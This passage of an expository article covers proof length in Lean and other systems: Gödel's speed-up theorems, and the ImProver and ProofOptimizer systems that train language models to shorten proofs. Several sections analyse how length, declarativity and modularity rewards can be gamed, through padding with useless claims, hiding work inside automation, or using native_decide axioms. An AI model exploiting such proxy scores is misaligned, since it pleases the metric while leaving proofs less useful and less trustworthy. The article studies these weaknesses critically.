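The conflict Kinyon imagined almost occurred in the experiment. One proof has 192 steps and another has 195, but the longer proof has lighter clauses and a shorter longest chain. Kinyon wonders whether the longer proof is simpler, then avoids the question by searching until he finds a proof shorter than both.

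This result comes from one theorem, with an expert adjusting the settings by hand, so the size of the reduction may not carry over to other proofs. It shows that length and the other measures often improve together when the starting proof is very bad, but start to conflict once the easy reductions have been made. The reported length is also a little suspect because Prover9 doesn't count rewriting steps by default, so a proof with a lower reported length can contain many more of them.

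### Why length depends on the system

The length of a proof depends on what its author may assume. `swap` has a two-token proof because Lean comes with the right lemma, and a one-token proof because Mathlib includes `tauto`. Proof lengths are therefore comparable only when the axioms, library and tactics are fixed.

The logician Kurt Gödel found in 1936 that changing the axioms can change the length of a proof without limit. An example is the sentence "Peano arithmetic cannot prove this sentence in fewer than a googolplex symbols," where Peano arithmetic is the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers. If Peano arithmetic had a proof that short, it could also verify that the proof exists, and so refute the sentence it had just proved. The sentence is therefore true, assuming that the axioms are consistent. Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex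 symbols, but that proof is unimaginably long. Adding "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as an axiom turns the earlier argument that the sentence is true into a short proof.

Gödel's own theorem compares arithmetics of different orders. First-order arithmetic talks about numbers, second-order arithmetic also talks about sets of numbers, and so on upwards. Write Lᵢ(φ) for the smallest number of steps in a proof of φ in i-th order arithmetic. The theorem says that no computable function f satisfies

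$$L_i(\varphi) \le f(L_{i+1}(\varphi))$$

for every φ that i-th order arithmetic can prove. However fast a computable function grows, some theorem has a proof in the stronger system that is shorter by more than that. Gödel published no proof. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known one for the usual language of arithmetic, with addition and multiplication.

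If length is measured in symbols instead of steps, a similar result has a one-paragraph proof, which Pudlak credits to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski. Let T be a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and let α be a statement that T can't prove. Suppose some computable function f bounds how much adding α as an axiom shortens proofs. For any sentence φ, the statement "α or φ" has a very short proof once α is an axiom. So if T alone proves "α or φ", f gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof in T, and a program could determine whether T proves it by checking every proof up to that limit. But T proves "α or φ" exactly when T together with "not α" proves φ. The program would therefore decide what follows from T and "not α", which no program can do.

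The effect doesn't even require new theorems. Gödel–Bernays set theory proves exactly the same statements about sets as the standard system, ZF, but its proofs of some of them are shorter by more than any fixed number of repeated exponentials.

The statements in these arguments are artificial. According to Pudlak, logicians can show that a natural statement has no short proof only when the proof system is very weak. So there is no reason to expect a new axiom to make the 4,357-line olympiad proof drastically shorter. New lemmas and stronger tactics are much more common reasons for Lean proofs to get shorter.

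### Finding the shortest proof

Anyone who has a proof of 200 symbols can in principle find the shortest proof by checking every string of fewer than 200 symbols. In practice there are far too many strings to check. With 100 different symbols, there are already 10⁶⁰ strings of length 30.

Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann in a 1956 letter how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. If the time grew only like n or n², he wrote, a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Buss points out that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that fast would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false.

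Finding the shortest proof is even harder when length is measured in steps. Pudlak reports a theorem, also by Buss, that for one version of a standard proof system no algorithm can decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most n steps. A single step can contain expressions of any size, so there is no finite list of candidates to check. Counting tokens in Lean causes a similar problem. A number is one token however many digits it has, so there are infinitely many scripts of ten tokens. This rules out a simple search through all of them, though it doesn't prove that the shortest script is uncomputable.

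A reward for shortening a proof therefore can't depend on how close the result is to the shortest possible. Gu and colleagues use the relative shortening. If x is the original proof and y is a valid proof no longer than x, the reward is

$$R(x, y) = \frac{|x| - |y|}{|x|},$$

and otherwise it is zero. (The paper prints the fraction with its sign reversed, which would penalise shorter proofs.) Lean and a token counter are enough to compute this, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. Turning the padded proof of `swap` into the three-line one earns (30 − 7)/30, or about 0.77. A model that receives the three-line proof and returns it unchanged earns nothing, although it ends with the same proof.

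Cutting a proof from 100 tokens to 50 earns a reward of 0.5 whether the shortest proof has 49 tokens or 5. If every attempt earns zero, the trainer can't tell whether the original was already as short as possible or the model missed a shorter proof. The reward also gives no credit for a longer proof that leads to a shorter one. Kinyon went from a proof of length 192 to one of length 216 before he reached 150, and the proof of length 216 would have earned zero when measured against the one of length 192.

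## Training models to write shorter proofs

Language models shortened proofs before anyone trained them to do it. Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever introduced GPT-f in 2020 to find proofs in the Metamath system. According to Gu and colleagues, it also found 23 valid proofs that were shorter than the ones in Metamath's library. Later researchers made shortening the goal, first by prompting existing models and then by training new ones.

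### Asking a model for a better proof

Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues (2025) treat rewriting a valid proof as a separate task in *ImProver*. Their system gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a theorem with a valid proof and a description of the score to improve. The prompt also includes the goals that remain after each tactic, ten examples of good rewrites, and relevant passages from Mathlib and a Lean handbook. GPT-4o writes three versions in each of five rounds, and each new round starts from the best version and its error messages. If no version is valid, ImProver returns the original proof.

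The length score is the number of tactic calls. The other main score, declarativity, is the share of those calls that are `have` steps with a written-out claim:

$$\text{declarativity} = \frac{\text{number of have steps that state their claim}}{\text{number of tactic calls}}.$$

A `have` step proves an intermediate claim that later steps can use, so a proof with many of them looks more like a written argument. But scoring a proof by the fraction of its tactics that are `have` steps rewards padding. The padded proof of `swap` scores 3/4, because three of its four tactics are `have` steps, and the three-line proof scores 0. A mixed score, which gives −1 for every tactic and +5 for every `have` step, also rewards padding. The padded proof gets 15 − 4 = 11, the three-line proof gets −3, and each further useless claim adds 4. Ahuja and colleagues warned about such "degenerate solutions" and tried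 to prevent them by showing GPT-4o human-written examples instead of relying on the score alone.

Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues (2024) originally listed "readable" in their abstract among the qualities one might want in a proof, but by 2025 they had changed it to "declaratively structured". The new term is safer because their experiments measured the scores and whether Lean accepted the proofs, not readability.

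ImProver shortened about a third of the human-written proofs it received, and cut those by more than half on average.

| Source of the proofs | Average reduction, all proofs | Share of proofs shortened | Average reduction, shortened proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook | 30.5% | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| Compfiles, competition problems | 18.9% | 34.6% | 54.5% |
| Mathlib | 6.2% | 11.5% | 53.7% |
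| All three | 21.0% | 35.4% | 55.3% |

GPT-4o with a plain prompt shortened proofs by only 3.7% on average, but it did not get repeated attempts. In a separate test on textbook proofs, the plain prompt achieved a 7.0% reduction. Showing the remaining goals and changing the output format raised this to 8.0%, and adding examples raised it to 9.3%. Allowing five attempts raised it to 15.4%, and allowing fifteen raised it to 23.5%. The full ImProver system, which also corrects errors over several rounds and looks up documentation, reached 34.9%. Most of ImProver's advantage therefore seems to come from making more attempts and correcting errors.

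One competition proof shows how shortening can remove `have` steps. The lemma is that if a symmetric relation pairs each x with exactly one partner, then the partner of x's partner is x. The original proof calls x's partner y and y's partner w, then states and proves that x = w. ImProver's version cuts the number of tactics from 12 to 6 by putting the reason for x = w directly inside a rewriting command, so the equation no longer appears in the script. The length score therefore improves, while the declarativity score falls from 2/12 to 0.

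### How ProofOptimizer learns to shorten

A prover's output can be far longer than a textbook proof, and Gu and colleagues found that prompting did little to shorten it. They wanted to train a model instead, but there was no large collection of long proofs paired with shorter versions, so ProofOptimizer generates its own pairs.

The team started from mathematical problems with solutions in ordinary language. They trained a model to turn each solution into a Lean outline, usually of two to ten steps, with `sorry` in place of the details. They then made each step a separate theorem, which gave 518,000 in total. Discarding those that standard automation could prove immediately left 307,000. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open-source prover, got four attempts at each and proved 145,000. These proofs became the training material. Their median length is 204 tokens, and the longest has 10,958.

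The model that learns to shorten them has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the main training method, called expert iteration, it learns from its own successes:

1. The model writes four shorter versions of each proof.
2. Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the shortest valid version becomes the starting proof for the next round.
3. If that version is at most 0.8 times as long as the proof it came from, the pair becomes a training example.
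4. The team trains the model on these examples and starts again.

The 0.8 limit keeps the model from learning trivial edits. Suppose the model cuts a proof from 100 tokens to 75 in one round and from 75 to 55 in the next. Both cuts are large enough to become training examples. The second round also adds a pair made of the 100-token and 55-token proofs, so the training data includes a bigger simplification than the model made in either round.

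Gu and colleagues also trained a version with reinforcement learning, starting from the model after two rounds of expert iteration. The reward is the relative shortening described earlier; the ICLR 2026 version of the paper prints its formula with the correct sign. They used a variant of GRPO in which the model makes eight attempts at each proof, and an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the eight, without division by the standard deviation.

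Suppose the original has 100 tokens, and four of the eight attempts are valid. The average reward in this example is 0.1.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, 50 tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Valid, 80 tokens | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Valid, 90 tokens | 0.1 | 0 |
| Valid, 120 tokens | 0 | −0.1 |
| Four invalid attempts | 0 each | −0.1 each |

Training favours the 50-token proof most. It neither encourages nor discourages the 90-token proof, even though that proof is shorter than the 100-token original. It discourages the 120-token proof as strongly as an invalid one, so the model learns to leave out the extra 20 tokens even if they make a difficult step clear.

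### Better single attempts, less variety

The team tested ProofOptimizer on proofs that Goedel-Prover-V2 had written for two benchmarks. The 194 proofs from miniF2F, a collection of mostly competition problems, average 334 tokens. The 75 from PutnamBench, which draws on an American undergraduate contest, average 1,468.

A program called a linter first deletes tactics that don't change the goal. This alone shortens the miniF2F proofs by an average of 9.2% and the PutnamBench proofs by 7.4%. The table shows how much each model removes from the cleaned proofs. An invalid attempt counts as no reduction.

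| Model | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| 7B model before this training | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

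Reinforcement learning makes a single attempt much better, but it also makes the attempts more alike, so making 32 of them helps less. On PutnamBench, the best of 32 attempts is worse than with expert iteration alone. This fits the earlier finding by He and colleagues that GRPO mostly reinforces proofs the model was already likely to write. In the last row, the most extreme case, 31 extra attempts add less than one percentage point. Although training on the test proofs would be cheating in most benchmarks, it is legitimate here because the aim is to shorten those proofs and Lean checks the results.

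The team also tried to repair failed attempts by giving them to Goedel-Prover-V2 with Lean's error messages. On miniF2F, the prover fixed 62% of them, but only 2.7% of the repaired proofs were shorter than the best one ProofOptimizer had already found. Cleaning the repaired proofs with the linter raised this to 4.8%. Most of the repaired PutnamBench proofs were longer than the originals.

### Shortening the same proof repeatedly

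ProofOptimizer shortens proofs most when it is run repeatedly. In each round, it writes 64 versions of a proof, keeps the shortest valid one, and starts the next round from that. Gu and colleagues ran six such rounds with the expert-iteration model, whose attempts vary more, and then two more with 1,024 versions each.

| Average length in tokens | Original | After linter | Round 1 | Round 6 | Round 8 |
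|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 334 | 302 | 144 | 104 | 75 |
| PutnamBench | 1,468 | 1,359 | 1,123 | 969 | 811 |

Proofs shrink by an average of 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench. Average length falls less, by about 78% and 45%, because short proofs shrink by a larger percentage and the per-proof average counts every proof equally. Many miniF2F proofs end up as a single step, typically a call to an automation tactic such as `linarith`, so the 87.9% partly reflects how much Lean's automation can do. Most of the shortened proofs also run faster, though a few are much slower.

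Like the reward, the procedure never accepts a longer proof as a step toward a shorter one, so it can miss shorter proofs that require a detour like Kinyon's.

Seed-Prover's four olympiad proofs were too long for the model to handle whole. The team split each one into its existing lemmas, between 14 and 88 per problem, shortened each lemma's proof separately and reassembled the full proof.

| IMO 2025 problem | Original tokens | Shortened tokens | Reduction |
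|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% |

This took about 3,000 hours of computing per problem on H100 graphics processors. The proof of Problem 1 still has more than 20,000 tokens and is probably tedious to read.

The lemma statements did not change, because the team had fixed them in advance. This preserved the large-scale structure of the proofs, but also any redundant lemmas. The token count excludes these statements, so the reported reductions don't measure how much unnecessary material remains in them.

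### A proof cut from 1,097 tokens to 76

Shortening works very well on a problem from the 1968 Putnam contest, which asks for a proof that

$$\frac{22}{7} - \pi = \int_0^1 \frac{x^4(1-x)^4}{1+x^2}\,dx.$$

The function inside the integral is positive between 0 and 1, so the equation also shows that 22/7 is slightly larger than π. The main idea is to divide the polynomial on top by 1 + x², which gives

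$$\frac{x^4(1-x)^4}{1+x^2} = x^6 - 4x^5 + 5x^4 - 4x^2 + 4 - \frac{4}{1+x^2}.$$

The rest is routine. The integral of 4/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1 is π, and the polynomial terms give

$$\frac{1}{7} - \frac{4}{6} + \frac{5}{5} - \frac{4}{3} + 4 = \frac{22}{7}.$$

The prover's shortest proof has 1,097 tokens. It first proves the required equation with its two sides swapped, under the name `h_main`. Within `h_main`, it separately proves that 1 + x² isn't zero, that the polynomial division is correct, and that the two integrals are equal. It then derives the equation in its original order from `h_main`, names it `h_final`, and uses it to close the goal.

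ProofOptimizer's version has 76 tokens. If f(x) stands for the left side of the division formula and g(x) for the right side, it looks like this:

```lean
  simp_rw [show ∀ x : ℝ, f x = g x by
    intro x
    field_simp
    ring]
  ring_nf
  norm_num <;> linarith [Real.pi_pos]
```

The first command replaces f with g inside the integral, after `field_simp` and `ring` have checked that the two functions are equal. The last two lines calculate the integral and compare it with 22/7 − π. The statement that f equals g, written in full, takes up 60 of the 76 tokens, so the short proof consists mostly of the one idea a reader needs. In the original, that idea is surrounded by restatements and routine checks.

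Gu and colleagues don't report having people compare the long and short proofs, so their evidence that shortening improves readability consists of examples like this one. Training on shortened proofs gave a 2% gain, but that is a small difference between only two models, one trained on originals averaging 147 tokens and the other on shortened versions averaging 85. Even if the gain is real, proofs that are better for training a model aren't necessarily easier for people to read.

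### Rewarding structure as well as length

In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) train a small model, as Gu's team did, but keep ImProver's choice of scores. They start from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and train it separately for each score. The model writes several versions of each proof. Valid versions that improve the score enough count as winners, and the rest count as losers. The model then learns from pairs to prefer winners to losers, and better winners to worse ones. The next round mixes new attempts with some old ones to keep the model from drifting towards a few repetitive edits. Performance peaked after two or three rounds.

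One score is again the number of tactic calls, and another is the number of lemmas that the script names. The third, modularity, is a more careful attempt to reward intermediate claims. It counts a claim only if:

- it does not repeat an earlier goal or merely reword the goal it helps to prove,
- its own proof takes more than two steps, and
- the rest of the proof needs it.

To apply the last condition, a program starts with the claims that the main argument uses, adds any claims used to prove those, and continues until it finds no more. If claim A is used only to prove claim B, and nothing uses B, neither counts. The padded proof of `swap` scores zero on modularity, despite its high declarativity score, because each of its claims takes only one step to prove.

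These rules still leave room for padding. One of the paper's examples concerns two systems of modal logic, KD and KDB. The theorem says that KDB proves everything KD does, and the original proof takes one line. It cites a library lemma that reduces the theorem to a comparison of axioms, then calls automation to show that KDB has all of KD's axioms. The rewritten proof makes two separate claims:

1. If KDB has all of KD's axioms, then KDB proves everything KD does.
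2. KDB has all of KD's axioms.

The modularity score rises from 0 to 2. But claim 1 is a special case of the library lemma that the original proof cites. Its proof introduces the assumption, applies the lemma and then applies the assumption, and these three steps are just enough for the claim to count. Citing the lemma directly would take one step, which is too few. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't exclude every questionable way of splitting up a proof. This one is arguably harmless, since some readers may like to see the two parts laid out, but it raises the score just as a useful decomposition would.

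The test used human-written proofs from seven Lean projects. Each model had 16 attempts per theorem, and the table gives the average improvement of the best attempt.

| Model | Tactics removed | Named lemmas removed | Modular claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model before training | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| The same model with extra information in the prompt | 0.236 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| ImProver 2 | 0.330 | 0.206 | 0.143 |
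| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.120 |
| The same GPT-5 with extra information in the prompt | 0.875 | 0.315 | 0.183 |

The extra information (the goals after each tactic, an explanation of the proof in ordinary language, and the relevant definitions and lemmas) accounts for over half of ImProver 2's gain on length. Almost all of the gain on the other two scores comes from training. GPT-5 with the same information beats ImProver 2 on every score, so the small model's advantages are that it costs less and can be run locally.

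The average improvements look tiny because most proofs don't change. The length model shortened about 12% of the proofs, by an average of nearly three tactics each. Results also vary greatly between projects. The model removed an average of 1.28 tactics per proof in HepLean, a physics library, but only 0.016 in Mathlib, or about one tactic in every 60 proofs.

The Mathlib result helps explain why the original ImProver did so badly there. It is more likely that Mathlib's contributors had already made the proofs short than that GPT-4o struggled to write any new valid proof because research-level theorems were harder, as the ImProver paper suggested. ImProver 2's other models did find valid rewrites, and they made larger than average improvements on Mathlib, removing 0.306 named lemmas and adding 0.163 modular claims per proof.

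Showing a model the goals after each tactic helped in both ImProver projects. When Ahuja's team tested the three kinds of information on proof length, the goals helped most. But on long machine-written proofs from PutnamBench, Gu and colleagues found that adding the goals to GPT-4o's prompt lowered its best-of-32 length reduction from 18.2% to 15.9%. The goals may have hurt because they make an already long prompt much longer.

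Ahuja and colleagues say they did not ask library maintainers which versions they prefer. They regard their scores as proxies and suggest that later work could train directly on maintainers' preferences.

### What happens to useful claims

Some of what these systems remove is clearly waste, such as tactics that do nothing, equations that repeat the goal, and claims that the proof never uses. ImProver 2 found an unused claim in a 2024 olympiad proof by AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, and cut that proof from 80 tactics to 54. It also removes repetition. A lemma in HepLean splits into eight cases, and the original proof simplifies each one with its own long list of facts. The new version runs the same commands on all eight, which reduces the proof from 43 tactics to 24.

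A length reward treats a useful claim much like a useless one. Suppose a claim takes s tokens to state and m tokens to prove, and the proof uses it k times. Writing it as a `have` step costs four tokens for the word `have`, the name and the punctuation, plus one token for each use. The alternative is to repeat the claim's proof wherever the argument needs it. If Lean accepts the proof in those places without further changes, the two options cost

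$$\text{named: } 4 + s + m + k, \qquad \text{repeated: } km.$$

Naming a claim that is used only once always adds s + 5 tokens to a proof, where s is the number of tokens needed to state the claim. For the claim x = w in the olympiad lemma, that is eight tokens. Naming a claim that takes 10 tokens to state and 12 to prove shortens the proof if the claim is used three times, but not if it is used twice. The reward therefore preserves claims that save enough repetition. It always favours removing a claim used only once, though a reader may most want to see such a claim when it is the key step in the argument.

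Counting tactics has a similar effect, since a `have` step is a tactic. On the theorem about KD and KDB, a length reward would favour the one-line proof, while the modularity reward favours the longer one. The choice between them depends on who will read the proof. Someone maintaining a library of hundreds of such comparisons may well prefer one-line proofs, but a student new to modal logic probably wouldn't.

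None of these measures counts comments, so a model is neither rewarded nor penalized for explaining its steps in them. ImProver 2 added explanatory comments to several of its rewrites, including the one about KD and KDB, although its prompt asked for none.

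## How automation hides work from length measures

Many of the proofs that ProofOptimizer shortened became a single call to an automation tactic. Such a call counts as one token, however many steps the tactic runs. A shorter script may therefore involve less work, or the work may have moved into the tactic, where the score doesn't count it.

Automation can do the work of a proof in four ways. A tactic can search for a long time and find a short argument, or it can find a long argument and write all of it into the proof term. It can also write a short term that makes the kernel do a calculation, or run compiled code outside the kernel and add the result to the proof as an axiom. The table shows which measures count the work in each case.

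| What the tactic does | Example | Script length | Size of the proof term | Compile time | Time to recheck the term | List of axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and finds a short argument | `tauto` | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Searches and leaves a long certificate | `omega` | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Leaves a calculation to the kernel | `decide` | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Runs compiled code | `native_decide` | no | no | yes | no | yes |

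Counting tactic calls gives the same answers as script length. Compile time registers all four, which is one reason to consider a score based on Lean's heartbeats. (Authors can also move work into library lemmas, but that takes no automation.)

### Searches that leave a short argument

When `tauto` proves `swap`, the proof term can be as simple as one written by hand, because it doesn't include the failed attempts. If a tactic can choose among ten lemmas at each of five stages, there are 100,000 possible chains, but the term contains only the five steps of the chain that succeeded.

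Readers don't need to see the search's failed attempts, but Lean repeats the search every time someone compiles the file. Authors can avoid this with `exact?`, which searches the library for a lemma and suggests a line such as `exact h.symm` to paste in its place. The pasted line compiles faster and names the fact that the proof depends on. But it has two tokens where `tauto` has one, so the proof that keeps the search gets a better length score.

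### Searches that leave a certificate

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check once you have the right extra information, which computer scientists call a certificate. The manual for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, has a small example in Rocq's *Micromega*. The task is to show that no integer x satisfies both −x² ≥ 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0. A tactic called `psatz` passes the problem to an outside program, which returns the combination

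$$2(x-1) + (x-1)^2 + (-x^2) = -1.$$

If x satisfied both conditions, every term on the left would be at least zero, so the sum couldn't be −1. Finding the right combination takes a search, but anyone can check it by expanding the brackets. The outside program uses approximate numerical methods and may miss a combination that exists. The tactic can fail as a result, but a false theorem can't pass, because Rocq checks the expansion exactly.

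Lean's `linarith` and `nlinarith` look for combinations of known inequalities that produce a contradiction. `omega` does a similar job for whole numbers, including remainders after division by a fixed number. The proof each tactic finds goes into the proof term, so the term can become very large while the script stays at one word.

The size of a proof term includes the work done by automation, but it doesn't show whether a reader would care about that work. Aryal found that the proofs in OpenAI's library are longer than Mathlib's mostly because they call more automation. Proofs can also be shortened by proving each repeated piece only once, and he measured how much of this possible saving they achieve. OpenAI's proofs achieve 31% of it and Mathlib's 73%. Among proofs that call no automation, the figures are 55% and 86%. The gap is smaller but still large, so automation probably explains some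 of the repetition and the way the proofs are organised explains the rest. Anyone who scores proof terms has to decide whether a call to `omega` counts as one step or as everything it generates.

`grind`, a newer and more general Lean tactic, makes this choice more pressing. It borrows techniques from SMT solvers, which combine logical search with special methods for subjects such as arithmetic. Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares it to a whiteboard where each part of the tactic writes the facts it discovers for the other parts to use. `grind` proves every goal by contradiction, so it adds the goal's negation to the assumptions. As Kinyon noted, many mathematicians prefer proofs that only go forward, and a `grind` proof may not be in an order that anyone would choose to read.

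According to Lean Language Reference's *What is grind?*, `grind` still produces an ordinary proof term for every fact it adds, so the kernel checks all of its work. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a fixed bug in which `grind` could treat one binary number as two different values and, in one case, built a proof that the kernel rejected.

`grind` can't hide every kind of work. Lean's *Init.Grind.Tactics* says it isn't designed for problems where the number of cases explodes, such as colouring a large graph. Its integer solver, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Linear Integer Arithmetic*, is complete for linear problems but treats a product such as x · x as a new variable with no known properties.

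These tactics also keep getting stronger. The August 2026 release extended `lia`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, to minimums and maximums, which removed the most common obstacle to using it in place of `omega`. The same release added an option, off by default, that makes Lean suggest proofs wherever an author has left one empty. For a + b = b + a, the suggestions include `grind` and `grind only`, which restricts the tactic to the lemmas listed after it. Readers can see from the list what the proof depends on, but each name adds to the token count.

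### Calculations in the kernel

`decide` proves statements that a program can settle by calculation. For example, it can show that the square of every natural number below 10 is less than 100:

```lean
example : ∀ n < 10, n * n < 100 := by decide
```

The proof term is essentially `of_decide_eq_true rfl`. The lemma `of_decide_eq_true` proves a statement if its decision procedure returns `true`, and `rfl` proves that the procedure's result equals `true` by computation. To check this, the kernel has to run the procedure on all ten numbers. If the statement covered the numbers below 1,000, the term would have the same shape, but the kernel would have a hundred times as many cases to check, provided Lean's recursion limits allowed it.

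The Lean Language Reference explains that `decide` does the calculation twice by default, once during elaboration and again in the kernel. Writing `decide +kernel` skips the first run. This version is faster but has three tokens instead of one, so the slower script again gets the better length score.

Proof by reflection uses the same method for whole families of theorems. Suppose an author needs to prove many logical formulas that are true whatever truth values their variables take. She can write a program that tries every combination of values, and prove once that any formula the program accepts is always true. The proof of each formula is then that general theorem plus `rfl`. For a formula with 20 variables, the program tries 1,048,576 combinations, none of which appears in the proof term.

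Two tactics with the same name can record different amounts of their calculation in the proof term. Rocq's `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, uses reflection and leaves most of the calculation to the kernel, while Mathlib's `ring` writes the steps into the proof term. The same identity can therefore have a small term in Rocq and a large one in Lean.

### Compiled code and the axioms it adds

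The kernel is slow at large calculations, so `native_decide` (also written `decide +native`) compiles the decision procedure to machine code and runs that instead. According to Lean's documentation, the underlying function compiles and runs a Boolean expression and, if the result is true, adds an axiom asserting that the expression is true. The kernel then accepts the axiom without repeating the calculation.

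Before Lean 4.29, all proofs that relied on running compiled code used the same general axioms, and the kernel called the compiler itself. Since then, each such calculation has added its own axiom. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026), which announced the change, shows a test theorem's list of axioms losing `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler` and gaining `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`. An author can click on the new name to jump to the tactic that added it.

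The change makes compiled calculations easier to find, but it means that any score that counts axioms creates a strange incentive. A proof with ten calculations that take a millisecond each now gains ten axioms, while a proof with one calculation that takes a day gains only one. Under the old system, both proofs would have had the same two axioms.

Accepting an axiom added by `native_decide` means trusting more than the kernel. A Lean library can attach a fast compiled replacement to a definition, and Lean does not require a proof that the two agree. If they disagree, `native_decide` can prove something false. According to the Lean manual, outside checkers couldn't check proofs of the older kind because they have no access to the compiler. With the newer kind, a checker can verify the rest of the proof but must accept the axiom. A trainer who doesn't want to reward this shortcut should reject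 proofs that use these axioms before measuring length.

`bv_decide`, a tactic for binary numbers of fixed width, uses an outside program called a SAT solver to search for a way to satisfy a logical formula. If there is none, the solver produces a certificate of that, which compiled Lean code then checks. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, explains in the discussion of Breitner's announcement that users have to trust the code that checks the certificate, but not the solver. According to the manual, this use of compiled code is generally trustworthy because the extra code is fixed and vetted.

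### Four shortened proofs with their timings

Gu and colleagues published four proofs with their running times before and after shortening. They chose two that became faster and two that became slower, so the examples show that shortening can have either effect, but not how often each occurs.

| Theorem | Original proof | Shortened proof | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `imo_1983_p6` | `nlinarith` with 18 supplied facts | `nlinarith` with 6 | 5.57 s | 1.20 s |
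| `mathd_numbertheory_765` | Checks 448 values | `omega` | 2.50 s | 0.50 s |
| `aime_1984_p1` | Finds a formula for the sequence | Expands every sum | 0.91 s | 10.84 s |
| `mathd_numbertheory_711` | Rules out most cases early | Checks every pair | 4.87 s | 74.63 s |

The 1983 olympiad problem is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle. The original proof gives `nlinarith` 18 facts to combine. The tactic first multiplies its facts together in pairs, so 18 facts produce 171 products before it adds the theorem's own assumptions. The shorter script gives it six facts, which produce 21. Shortening the proof removes waste here, because the tactic has less to search through and a reader can see which facts matter.

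The second proof also becomes shorter and faster. The theorem says that if x is a negative integer and 24x leaves remainder 15 when divided by 1,199, then x is at most −449. The original proof tries every number from −448 to −1. The shortened proof is the single word `omega`. Goedel-Prover-V2, the model that wrote the original, did not produce the shortened proof in 64 attempts.

`omega` is faster because it solves equations instead of listing cases. The assumption says that 24x = 1,199k + 15 for some integer k. Write x = y + 50k, where y is a new integer. Since 24 × 50 = 1,200, the equation becomes 24y + k = 15. Substituting k = 15 − 24y back into the formula for x gives

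$$x = 750 - 1199y.$$

If x is negative, y is at least 1, so x is at most 750 − 1,199 = −449. The single word `omega` in the script replaces a crude method with a better one that makes substitutions of this kind, although its exact steps may differ.

The problem from the 1984 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is an example of the opposite. Each term of a sequence is one more than the term before, and the first 98 terms add up to 137. The task is to show that the terms in even positions add up to 93. A person can do this in one line. Each of the 49 terms in even positions is one more than the term before it, so their sum is 49 more than the sum of the terms in odd positions, which makes it (137 + 49)/2 = 93.

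The original Lean proof misses this trick, but it does have a sensible plan. In about 80 lines, it proves that the nth term is u₀ + n, where u₀ is the value just before the first term. It then uses the total of 137 to work out 49u₀ = −2,357, and adds the even numbers up to 98 to get 2,450 − 2,357 = 93. The shortened proof has five tokens:

```lean
  simp_all [Finset.sum_range_succ]
  linarith
```

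The first line breaks the sums into their 98 and 49 separate terms and simplifies everything it can. The second combines the resulting equations. The proof earns a nearly perfect length reward, but it takes twelve times as long to run and no longer contains a formula for the sequence. Gu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the large proof terms that these steps create, so a measure of term size would probably have revealed it.

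The largest slowdown comes from removing a single step. The theorem is that if two positive whole numbers m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, then m + n is at least 72. Both proofs first show that mn = 8 × 112 = 896. They then assume for contradiction that m + n is at most 71, so neither number can exceed 71.

The original proof goes through the 71 possible values of m and tries `omega` on each. Once m is fixed, the equation mn = 896 is linear, and `omega` eliminates 69 of the values. The remaining two must be 28 and 32, since 28 × 32 = 896 and 28 + 32 = 60. The proof goes through the values of n only for these two, and rules them out because 28 and 32 have greatest common divisor 4.

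ProofOptimizer deleted the call to `omega`. The shorter script tries every value of n for every value of m, about 5,000 pairs, and takes 15 times as long. A check for redundant steps would have allowed the deletion because the step wasn't logically necessary, but the step saved computation that the length score doesn't measure.

Similar slowdowns occur in another system. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between a proof's length and its compile time, which they attribute to short tactics that run a lot of computation. When their system chose edits for length alone, compile time on miniF2F doubled on average because a few proofs became much slower.

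### Calculation, proof and the large computer proofs

Mathematicians argued about whether calculation belongs in a proof before they had computers to do it. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré considered a derivation of 2 + 2 = 4 by Gottfried Leibniz. It defines 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1, and then regroups:

$$2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4.$$

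Poincaré called the step-by-step derivation of 2 + 2 = 4 a verification rather than a proper proof, because it only restates its premises in another form. The logician Henk Barendregt later gave the name "Poincaré principle" to the corresponding rule that a formal proof doesn't have to record the steps of a calculation. Lean follows this rule, so its proof of 2 + 2 = 4 can be the single word `rfl`, and the kernel does the arithmetic.

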